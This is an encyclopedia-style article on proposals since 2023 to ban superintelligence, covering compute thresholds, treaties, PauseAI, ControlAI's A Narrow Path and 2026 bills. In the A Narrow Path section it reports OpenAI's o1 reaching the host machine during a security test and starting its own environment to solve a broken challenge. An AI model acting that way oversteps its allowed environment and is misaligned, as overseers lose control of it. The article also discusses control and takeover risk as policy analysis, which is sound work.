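# Proposals to prohibit the development of superintelligence

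## What superintelligence means and what a prohibition would forbid

Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system. Proposals to prohibit superintelligence would make it illegal to build, at least until certain conditions are met. Researchers and campaign groups have put them forward since 2023, at first as open calls and later as policy plans, a draft treaty and, in 2026, bills in Britain and the United States. The proposals differ over which systems to ban, how to enforce the ban and what would end it, but they rest on much the same argument.

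### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program may find moves that its makers could not have predicted, but it only plays chess. Narrow systems have beaten the best humans at Go and at recognising images for years, but the proposals do not target them.

General-purpose AI ranges much more widely, and its range is harder to foresee. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives the example of GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI trained it just to produce text accurately, and it came out with many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended, because predicting text well means learning something about the tasks that produced the text. (Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. His essay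 is itself one of the main proposals for a ban.)

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. But people differ enormously in what they can do, so there is no single human level to match, and any real system will be far above people at some things while still below them at others. Aguirre cites leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI, for their contract, as AI that brought in $100 billion. His own definition of "full" AGI is much more demanding than the usual one. It requires a system to perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and to pick up new skills as it goes, a standard no individual human meets. He uses "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. One writer's AGI can therefore be close to another's superintelligence, so the term a proposal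 uses is a poor guide to how much it would forbid.

Aguirre prefers to assess systems by their autonomy (how far they act without supervision), generality (how many kinds of task they can handle) and intelligence (how well they do them). A system can score high on one or two and remain a tool. He thinks the danger lies in combining all three at or above the level of the best humans, and he would let developers build powerful "Tool AI" that lacks that combination.

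Many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade, according to the preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short public declaration of October 2025. Aguirre gives examples of companies pursuing AGI. OpenAI's charter commits it to developing AGI, and Meta has announced that it plans to build AGI and release it openly. The two goals may be close together, because once AI systems are as good as human researchers at AI research, they could build better systems, which could then do the same. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, and Aguirre expects it to carry AI well past the human level soon after AI reaches that level.

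### The argument for waiting

The simplest argument for a ban is that nobody should build a superintelligent system yet, because nobody knows how to control one and a failure of control could be permanent. A system that outthinks everyone could presumably also defeat attempts to correct it or switch it off.

Aguirre supports the claim about control by starting from how engineers make these systems. They let a system learn its behavior instead of specifying it, which produces an enormous set of numbers that nobody can read, much as nobody can read thoughts off a brain. Alignment, the problem of getting such a system to do what people want, requires working out what people want, building a system that reliably acts on it, and, hardest of all, building one that cares about it. An employee can follow every order without any commitment to the firm, and it is very hard to tell that employee from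 a loyal one from the outside.

Aguirre sometimes makes a stronger claim than a ban requires. He calls superhuman general-purpose AI inherently uncontrollable, and if that is right, a ban should never end. Elsewhere he allows that humanity may one day choose to build such systems, once it has the scientific understanding and governance to do so safely. The weaker claim that nobody yet knows how to build them safely is easier to defend, and it could support a ban that can later be lifted. The case for such a ban also requires that somebody could build these systems fairly soon, that the ban would hold, and that the danger avoided outweighs the benefits lost by waiting. People who accept that control is an unsolved problem still disagree about all three.

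Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, shares campaigners' worry about control. In his November 2026 essay "Superintelligence is Arriving", he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over AI a thousand times more capable than people in every field, the American broadcaster VOA reported. He asked AI researchers to leave the "default path", a much weaker request than a prohibition, but Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, reposted the essay in support of a ban.

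Some of the reasons for a ban would still apply if the control problem were solved. Aguirre argues that an obedient superintelligence would still concentrate power in a handful of companies or governments, replace most cognitive work, and tempt rival states to act before an adversary developed one. The preamble to the Statement lists economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties alongside extinction.

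### What kind of rule a prohibition is

Much regulation of dangerous products works by permission. A drug company may sell a new medicine once it has shown a regulator that the medicine is safe and effective. An AI law on this model would let a developer build a very powerful system once its safeguards were adequate. A prohibition would forbid the developer to build the system, whatever safeguards it offered.

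Some schemes ask for safeguards without requiring anyone's permission. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees them all. The commitments are voluntary, and none of them prohibits any kind of system.

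A pause, or moratorium, halts a class of work for a set time or until rules are ready, with the expectation that the work will resume. Headlines often confuse pauses with prohibitions. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, contains both. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would halt the training, modification and fine-tuning of any system that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and would keep unreleased systems of that size off the market. The halt would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established safety rules. The ban on superintelligence is a separate provision that applies according to what a system can do, so a model with modest abilities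 that took 10²⁵ operations to train would come under the pause but not the ban.

Prohibitions can also be conditional or permanent. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for one that lasts until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the safeguards a licensing law would demand, these conditions concern the state of science and public opinion, so no company could meet them by improving its own product. The Statement does not specify who would judge when they have been met.

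A permanent ban sets no conditions for lifting it. Aguirre compares his proposal to societies' limits on eugenics and on the bioengineering of humans, which most people would regard as permanent, but the ban he proposes is conditional. In practice the difference can be small, because a conditional ban lasts forever if its conditions are never met, and a later legislature can repeal a permanent one.

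Any ban must define what it forbids. The obvious way is a capability definition, which identifies a system by what it can do, such as outperform humans at most tasks. But a developer may learn what a system can do only after building it, which is too late for a ban on development. Some proposals therefore cover precursor capabilities, which could lead to superintelligence. Casar told reporters that his bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Many proposals also use a measurable proxy for capability, most often computation.

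### How training works, and why regulators count computation

Nearly all prominent AI systems today are neural networks, which are mathematical structures whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for good values for these weights. For example, a network learning to recognise what is in a photograph assigns a probability to each possible label, and a score measures how much probability went to the correct one. The training program works out which small changes to the weights would improve the score, makes them, and repeats the process with more examples. A language model starts in the same way, but it predicts the next fragment of text instead of a label. Developers then train it further by rewarding good answers.

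Every step of this is arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. In early 2025, Aguirre estimated that training models such as the GPT series, Claude and Gemini took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need roughly 200 million years for 10²⁵ operations and two billion years for 10²⁶. Aguirre uses an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, so the pause in the American bill would start at a scale that OpenAI had already passed by 2023.

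These numbers are useful to regulators because ordinary software and small research projects fall many orders of magnitude below them, so a rule that starts at 10²⁵ operations would leave almost everyone alone. The total is also easy to estimate by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Ten thousand chips that each run at 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform nearly 9 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days at full speed. The developer has to know the figure in advance to book the chips and pay for the electricity. Capability is harder to know in advance. More computation predictably improves certain technical scores, but Aguirre concedes that it is hard to predict which new abilities it will bring.

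A ban would also be easier to police because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so a government or group of governments would have few firms to watch. That would help with verification, in which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Aguirre would go further and build limits into the chips themselves, as phone makers build security features into phones.

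Running a trained model also takes computation. Aguirre estimates that 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second is enough for a GPT-4-class model to process text as fast as a person does, because the original GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion operations for each fragment of text and keeping up with human thought takes around seven fragments a second. Newer models also do better on hard problems when they spend more computation "thinking" before they answer. A limit on training alone would not restrict this computation, so Aguirre wants compute caps, meaning legal maximums, on both training and running models. But better methods let the same computation produce a more capable system, so any fixed cap becomes less effective as methods improve.

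### "Super intelligence" in American official usage

Since September 2026, the word has had a second meaning in the United States. On 22 September, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. A week later, he signed an executive order to make the change. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the official reason is that the new name conveys "the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today".

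Donald Trump's executive order applies the term "Super Intelligence" to everything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to its full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, by the law firm Wiley, summarises that definition as covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set. A program that suggests films would seem to qualify. The official American term therefore covers systems already in wide use, unlike the superintelligence that campaigners want to forbid, which does not exist.

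The order has had little legal effect so far. Arnold & Porter explain that it changes no statute and places no duty on private parties. It gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to send him draft legislation with a new federal definition, but only Congress could enact one. In late November Trump went further than the order, announcing that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. Neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

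Using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general has mostly made the debate over a ban less clear. When Trump told the United Nations "We will only encourage superintelligence", he was defending the growth of AI in general. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill the next day, and Casar responded as though Trump had endorsed what the bill would forbid. A VOA report from November defines "SI" as what people commonly call AI, then quotes Wang and Ansari using "superintelligence" in the older sense. The proposals for a prohibition all use the older sense, though each words it differently.

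### The main proposals

Besides Aguirre's essay, the Statement and the American bill, the main proposals are the calls of 2023, a policy plan by the campaign group ControlAI, a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a British bill. The institute is an American non-profit that has studied the control problem for two decades.

| Date | Proposal | Author or country | Type |
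|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Separate calls for a pause, a shutdown and a cap on computing power | Various researchers and campaigners | Public appeals |
| October 2024 | *A Narrow Path* | ControlAI | Policy plan for a prohibition |
| March 2025 | *Keep the Future Human* | Aguirre | Essay proposing a conditional prohibition that also covers AGI, with compute caps |
| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Future of Life Institute | Public statement calling for a conditional prohibition |
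| November 2025 | Draft treaty | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | International agreement for a prohibition |
| 2026 | British bill | United Kingdom | National legislation for a prohibition |
| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar, United States | National legislation combining a pause on large training runs with a prohibition |

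## The calls of 2023 for a pause, a shutdown and a cap on computing power

The campaign to ban superintelligence began with a much smaller request. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter the Future of Life Institute published within weeks of GPT-4's release, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months.

### The six-month letter

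The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that covered every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the six months, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The protocols would have to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Products already on the market and most AI research could continue.

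The letter set six months as a minimum, but it also included a vaguer condition with no date, that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Later proposals for a ban rest on similarly open-ended conditions. Some of the Future of Life Institute's own precedents also suggest an open-ended halt, since it listed human cloning and eugenics among the things that society had paused, and few people expect either pause to end. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) gives a closer match for a short halt. Scientists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources), agreed on rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and then went back to work.

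When the letter became public on 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Two days later, the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories. These early counts may be inaccurate, because the letter had leaked onto social media before its release and people had added false names. Some genuine signatories qualified their support. By 2026 the institute's page showed more than 31,000 signatures.

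The letter quickly got official attention. In the same week, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt a global framework for AI ethics. But the laboratories continued training. The institute suspected that they would have liked a pause but feared losing ground to competitors, in which case a voluntary request was unlikely to work unless everyone accepted it at once. That November, after the six months had ended, Miotti (2023) wrote in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* that companies were still developing increasingly powerful systems.

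By then the institute had also proposed milder measures, which would have restrained the laboratories without stopping them. In May, the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) recommended licensing for the most powerful systems, audits before large training runs, and international bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

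### Why nobody could apply "more powerful than GPT-4"

The letter contains no rule for comparing the power of models with different strengths, such as a new model that beats GPT-4 at programming but loses to it at translation. The pause also applied to training, so a laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to guess before it began whether the new model would be more powerful than GPT-4.

The institute replied that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. It did not name one. Nobody outside OpenAI could read a threshold off GPT-4 either, because the company had not published how much computation it used. (Aguirre's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is an estimate.)

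Even an agreed limit on training compute would not have matched the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4". One laboratory could use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on poor data and get a model worse than GPT-4, while another used 10²⁵ FLOP with better methods and got a model better than GPT-4. A limit set at GPT-4's estimated training compute would stop the first and let the second continue, the opposite of what the signatories asked for. They also asked for a verifiable pause but did not describe any means of verification.

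### Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had worked on alignment since 2001, refused to sign the letter. He explained why in TIME on the day it became public, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023). He thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but that the letter was wrong to focus on AI that could compete with humans. He was worried about what happens after AI surpasses them, and he thought a laboratory might cross that line without noticing.

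He thought six months was far too short. More than 60 years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it would not kill everyone, could easily take half as long. Engineers usually learn from failures, but he expected the first failure here to kill everyone.

So he wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If he could write the law freely, he might allow AI trained solely on problems in biology, without text from the internet, and stopped before it could talk or plan, but he would drop that exception if it complicated matters. Governments would shut down the large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train models. They would also set a ceiling on training computation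 and lower it over the years as methods improved. He gave no figure for the ceiling and no formal test for ending the moratorium. He said people could in principle survive building something much smarter than themselves, given enough preparation and new science, so the moratorium need not be permanent.

The most disputed part of the article was about enforcement. Yudkowsky wanted states to sign agreements at once and track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that would reduce the risk of large training runs.

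Readers argued over this passage on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, under a post of extracts from *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One objected that bombing a country that had never signed the treaty could not count as enforcing it. Another drew a comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention, and thought a state that stayed out and flagrantly built biological weapons might also face force once diplomacy and sanctions had failed. A third pointed out that Israel had bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Someone replied that in both cases a nuclear power had struck a state without nuclear weapons. The strikes are therefore weak evidence about China, the country that most worried the article's critics.

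### A cap and a single laboratory

Three papers from the autumn of 2023 supplied the numbers and institutions that the letter and the article had left out. Andrea Miotti, who worked at Conjecture and at the campaign group ControlAI, wrote two of them and co-wrote the other. The first, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposed giving one international institution a monopoly on advanced AI. Member countries would outlaw training runs outside the institution above a suggested threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

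Cloud companies would do much of the policing, since they already track how much computation their customers use. In the longer term, the members would keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that did not join or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

Researchers in the consortium would first try to build provably safe models that matched existing ones. They would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say under what conditions anyone outside the consortium could resume work. They concede that putting safety research in one place could slow it down, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

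Miotti then set out the cap as policy for the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) described the cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, as about the size of ChatGPT. Only the consortium could train above it, and developers in a band below it would have to prove to a regulator that their systems were safe. Miotti argued for a low cap on the grounds that GPT-4 already scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, that some researchers expected AGI within a few years, and that most AI work used far less than 10²⁴ FLOP. None of these reasons for caution favours 10²⁴ over 10²³ or 10²⁵. By Aguirre's estimate, GPT-4 had already exceeded the cap about twentyfold.

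Miotti's timetable was also ambitious. One major country would adopt a national cap and rehearse an emergency shutdown, perhaps by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Six months after the summit, governments would meet again to consider a treaty, and within a year most of the major AI powers would have signed it.

His draft treaty, modelled partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, would make each member prohibit the development, possession and use, for civilian or military purposes, of any system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Unlike the six-month letter, this would apparently have forced the withdrawal of GPT-4, which the public was already using. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards. The lower threshold is so low that a single chip running at 10¹⁵ operations per second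 would reach it in under twelve days, and a hundred such chips would reach the cap in about four months. Inspectors would therefore have to watch far more than the handful of giant data centres that train the leading models.

A separate clause of the treaty prohibits human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence, even those built with less computation than the cap allows. Miotti defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance in "most or all domains".

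Members would report where they kept large concentrations of advanced chips, protect whistleblowers, and refer suspected violators to the United Nations Security Council. They would also negotiate in good faith to create an agency to verify compliance, research how to control AI, and adjust the thresholds. The agency could lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The draft has no similar provision for lifting the outright ban, though the preamble implies that the ban should also last only until people can control the technology.

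The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, so two small states could bring it into force while the countries with leading laboratories stayed out. A member could leave on six months' notice by citing extraordinary events that jeopardised its supreme interests.

### PauseAI's conditions

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 after putting his job on hold because he worried about human extinction, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and later protested outside the Bletchley Park summit. It asks for a pause of indeterminate length, which it explicitly distinguishes from the six-month pause proposed in the letter.

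PauseAI kept GPT-4 as its reference point. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) counts a general model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10¹² parameters (weights), takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The computation test would probably cover a repeat of GPT-4's training run, if Aguirre's estimate is right. The capability test is meant to cover small models that better methods have made dangerous, but PauseAI concedes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong* that it is hard to enforce on a model that nobody has trained yet.

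The proposal exempts narrow systems, such as cancer detectors. PauseAI avoids defining "narrow", because developers would have a strong incentive to stretch the definition, and relies on its three tests instead. Training runs above a much smaller size, perhaps a billion parameters, would need approval from an international agency. The agency could permit a larger run if its developer could guarantee safety, an exception PauseAI wants because researchers may need bigger systems to learn how to make AI safe. The group accepts that the pause should be permanent if nobody solves alignment. It also wants strong democratic control over any safe superintelligence before anyone builds it.

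Chips would keep improving during a long pause, a problem that a six-month pause largely avoids. If their performance per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, developers could buy sixteen times as much computation for the same money after a decade. Lifting the pause all at once could then produce a sudden jump in capability. PauseAI would therefore also limit improvements in chips and the publication of better training methods, though it admits that software is harder to trace than hardware. It would impose sanctions on countries that broke the treaty, and it acknowledges that extreme cases might require military force.

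### From a halt to a forbidden capability

Later proposals still usually measured AI development by computation. Aguirre, whose first draft of what became *Keep the Future Human* dates from late 2023, wanted caps on it, and the pause in the American bill of 2026 starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure PauseAI uses. Later proposals also kept the idea of an international body, including some that stopped short of a ban. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum post announcing a review of treaty proposals since 2023, describes a treaty that would require strict oversight above a computation threshold and let an international network of government AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

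The bigger change was in what the proposals forbid. A halt above GPT-4 covers many systems that are nowhere near superintelligence, and it gets harder to defend as people come to rely on stronger models. Later campaigners focused on banning a capability, which had been one clause in Miotti's treaty. This let them oppose superintelligence without asking the public to give up the AI it already used, but it made the measuring problem harder. A regulator could at least test a new model against GPT-4, but there is no superintelligence to compare it with.

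## A Narrow Path (ControlAI, October 2024)

In October 2024 ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport, 2024), a plan that tries to get around the measuring problem by outlawing certain abilities that could lead to superintelligence, as well as superintelligence itself. *A Narrow Path* assumes that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and describes what governments would have to do to prevent that for at least 20 years. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, also wrote the draft treaty of 2023.

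*A Narrow Path* proposes a plan in three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately pass laws and set up regulators to stop anyone developing superintelligence. In Phase 1, Stability, they would create international institutions to keep the rules in force despite rivalry between states. In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers would learn to measure and predict intelligence well enough to build "transformative AI", which could automate much of human work but would stay under human control.

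### Why 20 years

Miotti explained the ban's 20-year length in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He and his co-authors expected that somebody could build superintelligence within three to 15 years, so the ban would have to last longer than even the slower estimate. The lower figure roughly follows a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The upper figure allows for the possibility that adding computation becomes less effective and progress has to come from better methods.

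Fixing a period also made the writers ask whether their measures together would stop superintelligence for that long, when it would have been easier to settle for measures that helped a bit. Miotti's other reason was that governments are slow. They would need to pass national laws, reach a global agreement, build institutions and fund new science, and people usually underestimate how long such things take. He thought a very fast effort might need less than 20 years, but he knew several people who considered 20 too few.

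The 20 years are a minimum, so the ban would not expire on a set date. Miotti agreed with his interviewer that nobody should build superintelligence for as long as it takes to understand and align such systems, and that a definite number gives people something to rally around.

Any limit on computation would need repeated revision over the 20 years. If chips kept improving at their 2006 to 2021 pace, the same money would buy 256 times as much computation by the end.

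### The ban on superintelligence itself

ControlAI has defined superintelligence in several ways. In the interview, Miotti described it as AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and in many cases smarter than all humans combined. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which sets out ControlAI's campaign, defines it as systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". The German edition of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* defines it as systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. An AI that outperformed every individual scientist but not the whole scientific community would meet Miotti's definition but not the plan's.

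The campaign plan also summarises the policy as a ban on the "deliberate" development of superintelligence. That would cover a company that openly set out to build superintelligence, but it might not cover one that trained a larger general model to sell a better product and got a superintelligence by accident. By Miotti's own account, this could easily happen, because developers cannot predict exactly what a training run will produce. The plan therefore needs rules that do not depend on what a developer meant to build.

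### The bans on precursor capabilities

*A Narrow Path* treats three precursor capabilities as too dangerous to allow. The most contested is the ability of AI to improve AI. The plan would bar AI from playing "a major role" in research or development that improves AI. This rule is meant to stop recursive self-improvement from outpacing human supervision and to protect the plan's other limits, which a self-improving system could outgrow. A language model that optimised its own parameters would break the rule, while a coding assistant that corrected a typo or wrote a trivial function would not.

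A Narrow Path introduces the term "found systems" to keep ordinary software out of its ban. Programmers write most software line by line, but developers find the weights of a system like ChatGPT by mathematical optimisation. The ban applies only when one found system improves another, so people could still improve AI themselves or use handwritten code to optimise other handwritten code. Miotti said the rule does not cover chip design, so Nvidia could use AI to design the chips that later models train on. That leaves one way for AI to speed up AI development, although the plan's computation limits would restrict what anyone could do with the better chips.

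An OpenAI engineer's use of a language model to write some of the code for the next model is a borderline case. Miotti gives GPT-4 "considerably" helping to develop GPT-5 as a clear violation, and software that transcribes an AI team's meeting as a clearly permitted use. He places other cases on a spectrum between these and would leave the hard ones to the courts, but he would require companies to have protocols against full self-improvement and to teach their employees about the danger. He acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic already described using their models to speed up their engineers. The rule would therefore have changed how the leading companies worked as soon as it took effect.

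A Narrow Path would also ban AI that can break out of its environment, meaning the virtual or physical limits within which its developer runs it. Such a system could defeat any other safeguard. Developers would have to show that they were not building systems with this ability. A developer that discovered the ability in a system would have to remove or constrain it. If the developer could do neither, then under the proposal the system should not exist.

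In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its model o1 was given a broken challenge during a computer-security test. The model gained access to the machine hosting the test, started a new environment there and used it to solve the challenge. It never left the server. Miotti had expected something like this soon, but not as soon as it happened. He counted it as breaking through one of several boundaries and conceded that people would dispute whether it was an escape, which is why he wants outside inspectors to decide such cases. These decisions would be difficult, because o1 got through partly thanks to a faulty test and might not break out of a well-built environment. A regulator would have to specify how secure an environment must be before breaking out of it counts as a forbidden ability.

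*A Narrow Path* would also prohibit "unbounded" AI, whose developer cannot say in advance what it will and will not be able to do. Engineers can work out how many cars a bridge will carry before they build it, and Miotti wants AI developers to give similar assurances. This is fairly easy for a narrow system. A network trained only on pictures of tumours that can output only text will not hack other systems. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, is far more powerful, but its developer can still be confident that it will produce only protein structures.

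Taken literally, the ban would cover almost all general-purpose models, since people are still discovering new abilities in a model a year after its release. Miotti's version is narrower, requiring developers to rule out only capabilities that the law treats as dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and letting them choose their own method. A developer might guarantee, for example, that a model had seen no chemical data in training. But Miotti adds that the model must not have worked out the chemistry from its other training, and a model trained on a wide range of English text will have encountered a good deal of chemistry in novels, news reports and cookery books. He believes that developers could set such bounds on general systems if they better understood how those systems work, though he says nobody has yet done it.

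According to ControlAI's summary, companies would have to show that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities before they could run it. Ideally they would know this before training it. Until the science allows that, a company's best evidence would probably come from things it controls in advance, such as the training data, the kinds of output the system can produce and the tools it can access.

### Licences and limits on computing power

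Some systems might become superhuman without breaking any of the precursor bans, so the plan also limits the general intelligence of AI to keep any system from reaching a superhuman level across general tasks. Since nobody can measure general intelligence directly, it does this mainly by requiring licences for models that exceed thresholds of computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), reports that the plan favours training computation over the number of parameters, one of PauseAI's tests, because regulators can monitor computation more easily.

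Miotti and Tolga Bilge, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, had already proposed different thresholds elsewhere. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would have regulated training from 10²¹ FLOP, and his *Taking control* would have reserved training above 10²⁴ for an international consortium. Bilge's draft treaty would have reserved training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibited it altogether above 2.5 × 10²⁵, slightly more than Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4. Governments had started regulating at higher levels and did not ban training above them. Scholefield and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, while an executive order by President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶.

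A Narrow Path proposes that national regulators, reasonably independent of politicians, enforce the licences. The regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences permanently and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and be able to shut down a customer's model.

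The plan also limits the total computing power of each data centre. Miotti compares this to "breakout time" in nuclear arms control, the time a country would need to make a bomb once it stopped obeying the rules. If the cap were 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about ten thousand chips running at 10¹⁵ each, a forbidden training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take a data centre more than three years. To finish in four months, the owner would have to smuggle in about 90,000 more chips, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. Miotti thought that spreading the run over many data centres would be inefficient, because the chips would have to exchange information over the internet, and that monitoring and sanctions could deal with it.

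Miotti acknowledged that computation is only a proxy for capability, and that better methods and heavier computation after training make it less reliable. The plan therefore includes a fail-safe in which governments would test AI systems against remote workers on the same tasks. A system that outperformed the workers would count as having crossed a threshold, however little computation had gone into it. Miotti chose this comparison because ordinary benchmarks mostly show how one AI compares with another, while he wants to know whether a model can do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job. He also expects that rapid recursive self-improvement could begin at about the human level.

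The fail-safe is hard to reconcile with another of Miotti's predictions. He argues that society would lose little from the ban because AI could automate the vast majority of labour without superintelligence. But much of that automation would involve systems that outperform remote workers, which would trigger the fail-safe. A narrow system that did only bookkeeping might reasonably be exempt. Governments would have to decide how many jobs an AI must do better than people before it counts as general.

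### The international bodies

National laws would not stop developers in countries without them, and governments might abandon their own rules if they saw rivals racing ahead. In Phase 1, countries would therefore agree on an international system modelled on the one for nuclear technology, with an International AI Safety Commission in the role of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Commission would track stocks of computing power, check that each country had a licensing system and enforced the safety conditions, and let countries monitor one another. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions.

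Miotti thinks inspectors could begin with existing methods, because large data centres are expensive, hard to hide and use a lot of electricity. Later, chips could carry mechanisms that check whether a training run has a valid licence and how much computation it uses. Inspectors would then know more about training runs than they can learn about nuclear material today.

The agreement would also stop the most dangerous systems from spreading, which would end the open release of weights for sufficiently powerful models. Miotti's interviewer objected that an institution controlling what everyone on Earth may build amounts to authoritarianism. He replied that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard, and few people think this makes the world totalitarian. He also thought that early restrictions would protect privacy, because a few large data centres are easy to watch, whereas only mass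 surveillance could keep people safe if dangerous AI ended up in every home.

To give countries a reason to join, the plan would set up a laboratory called GUARD (the Global Unit for AI Research and Development), which resembles the consortium Miotti and his colleagues proposed in 2023. Under military-grade security, GUARD would do research too risky for private companies, and the countries that signed the agreement would share whatever it proved safe. The interviewer asked what this would really offer a country such as Nigeria, given that most powerful discoveries can also do harm. Miotti accepted that GUARD might have to give some results only to member governments, but he did not say how a smaller member could be sure of getting its share.

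### What would allow more powerful AI

Phase 2 sets the condition for lifting the prohibition, which is a mature science of intelligence. Miotti compares current knowledge to the time before thermometers, when people could feel that one pot of water was hotter than another but had no scale. Scientists developed a scale through experiment, and he thinks they could do the same for intelligence. They would start with simple measures, such as the comparison with remote workers, and work towards a general theory. If governments knew how much intelligence made a system dangerous, they could set a limit below that level, with a safety margin, and allow everything under it.

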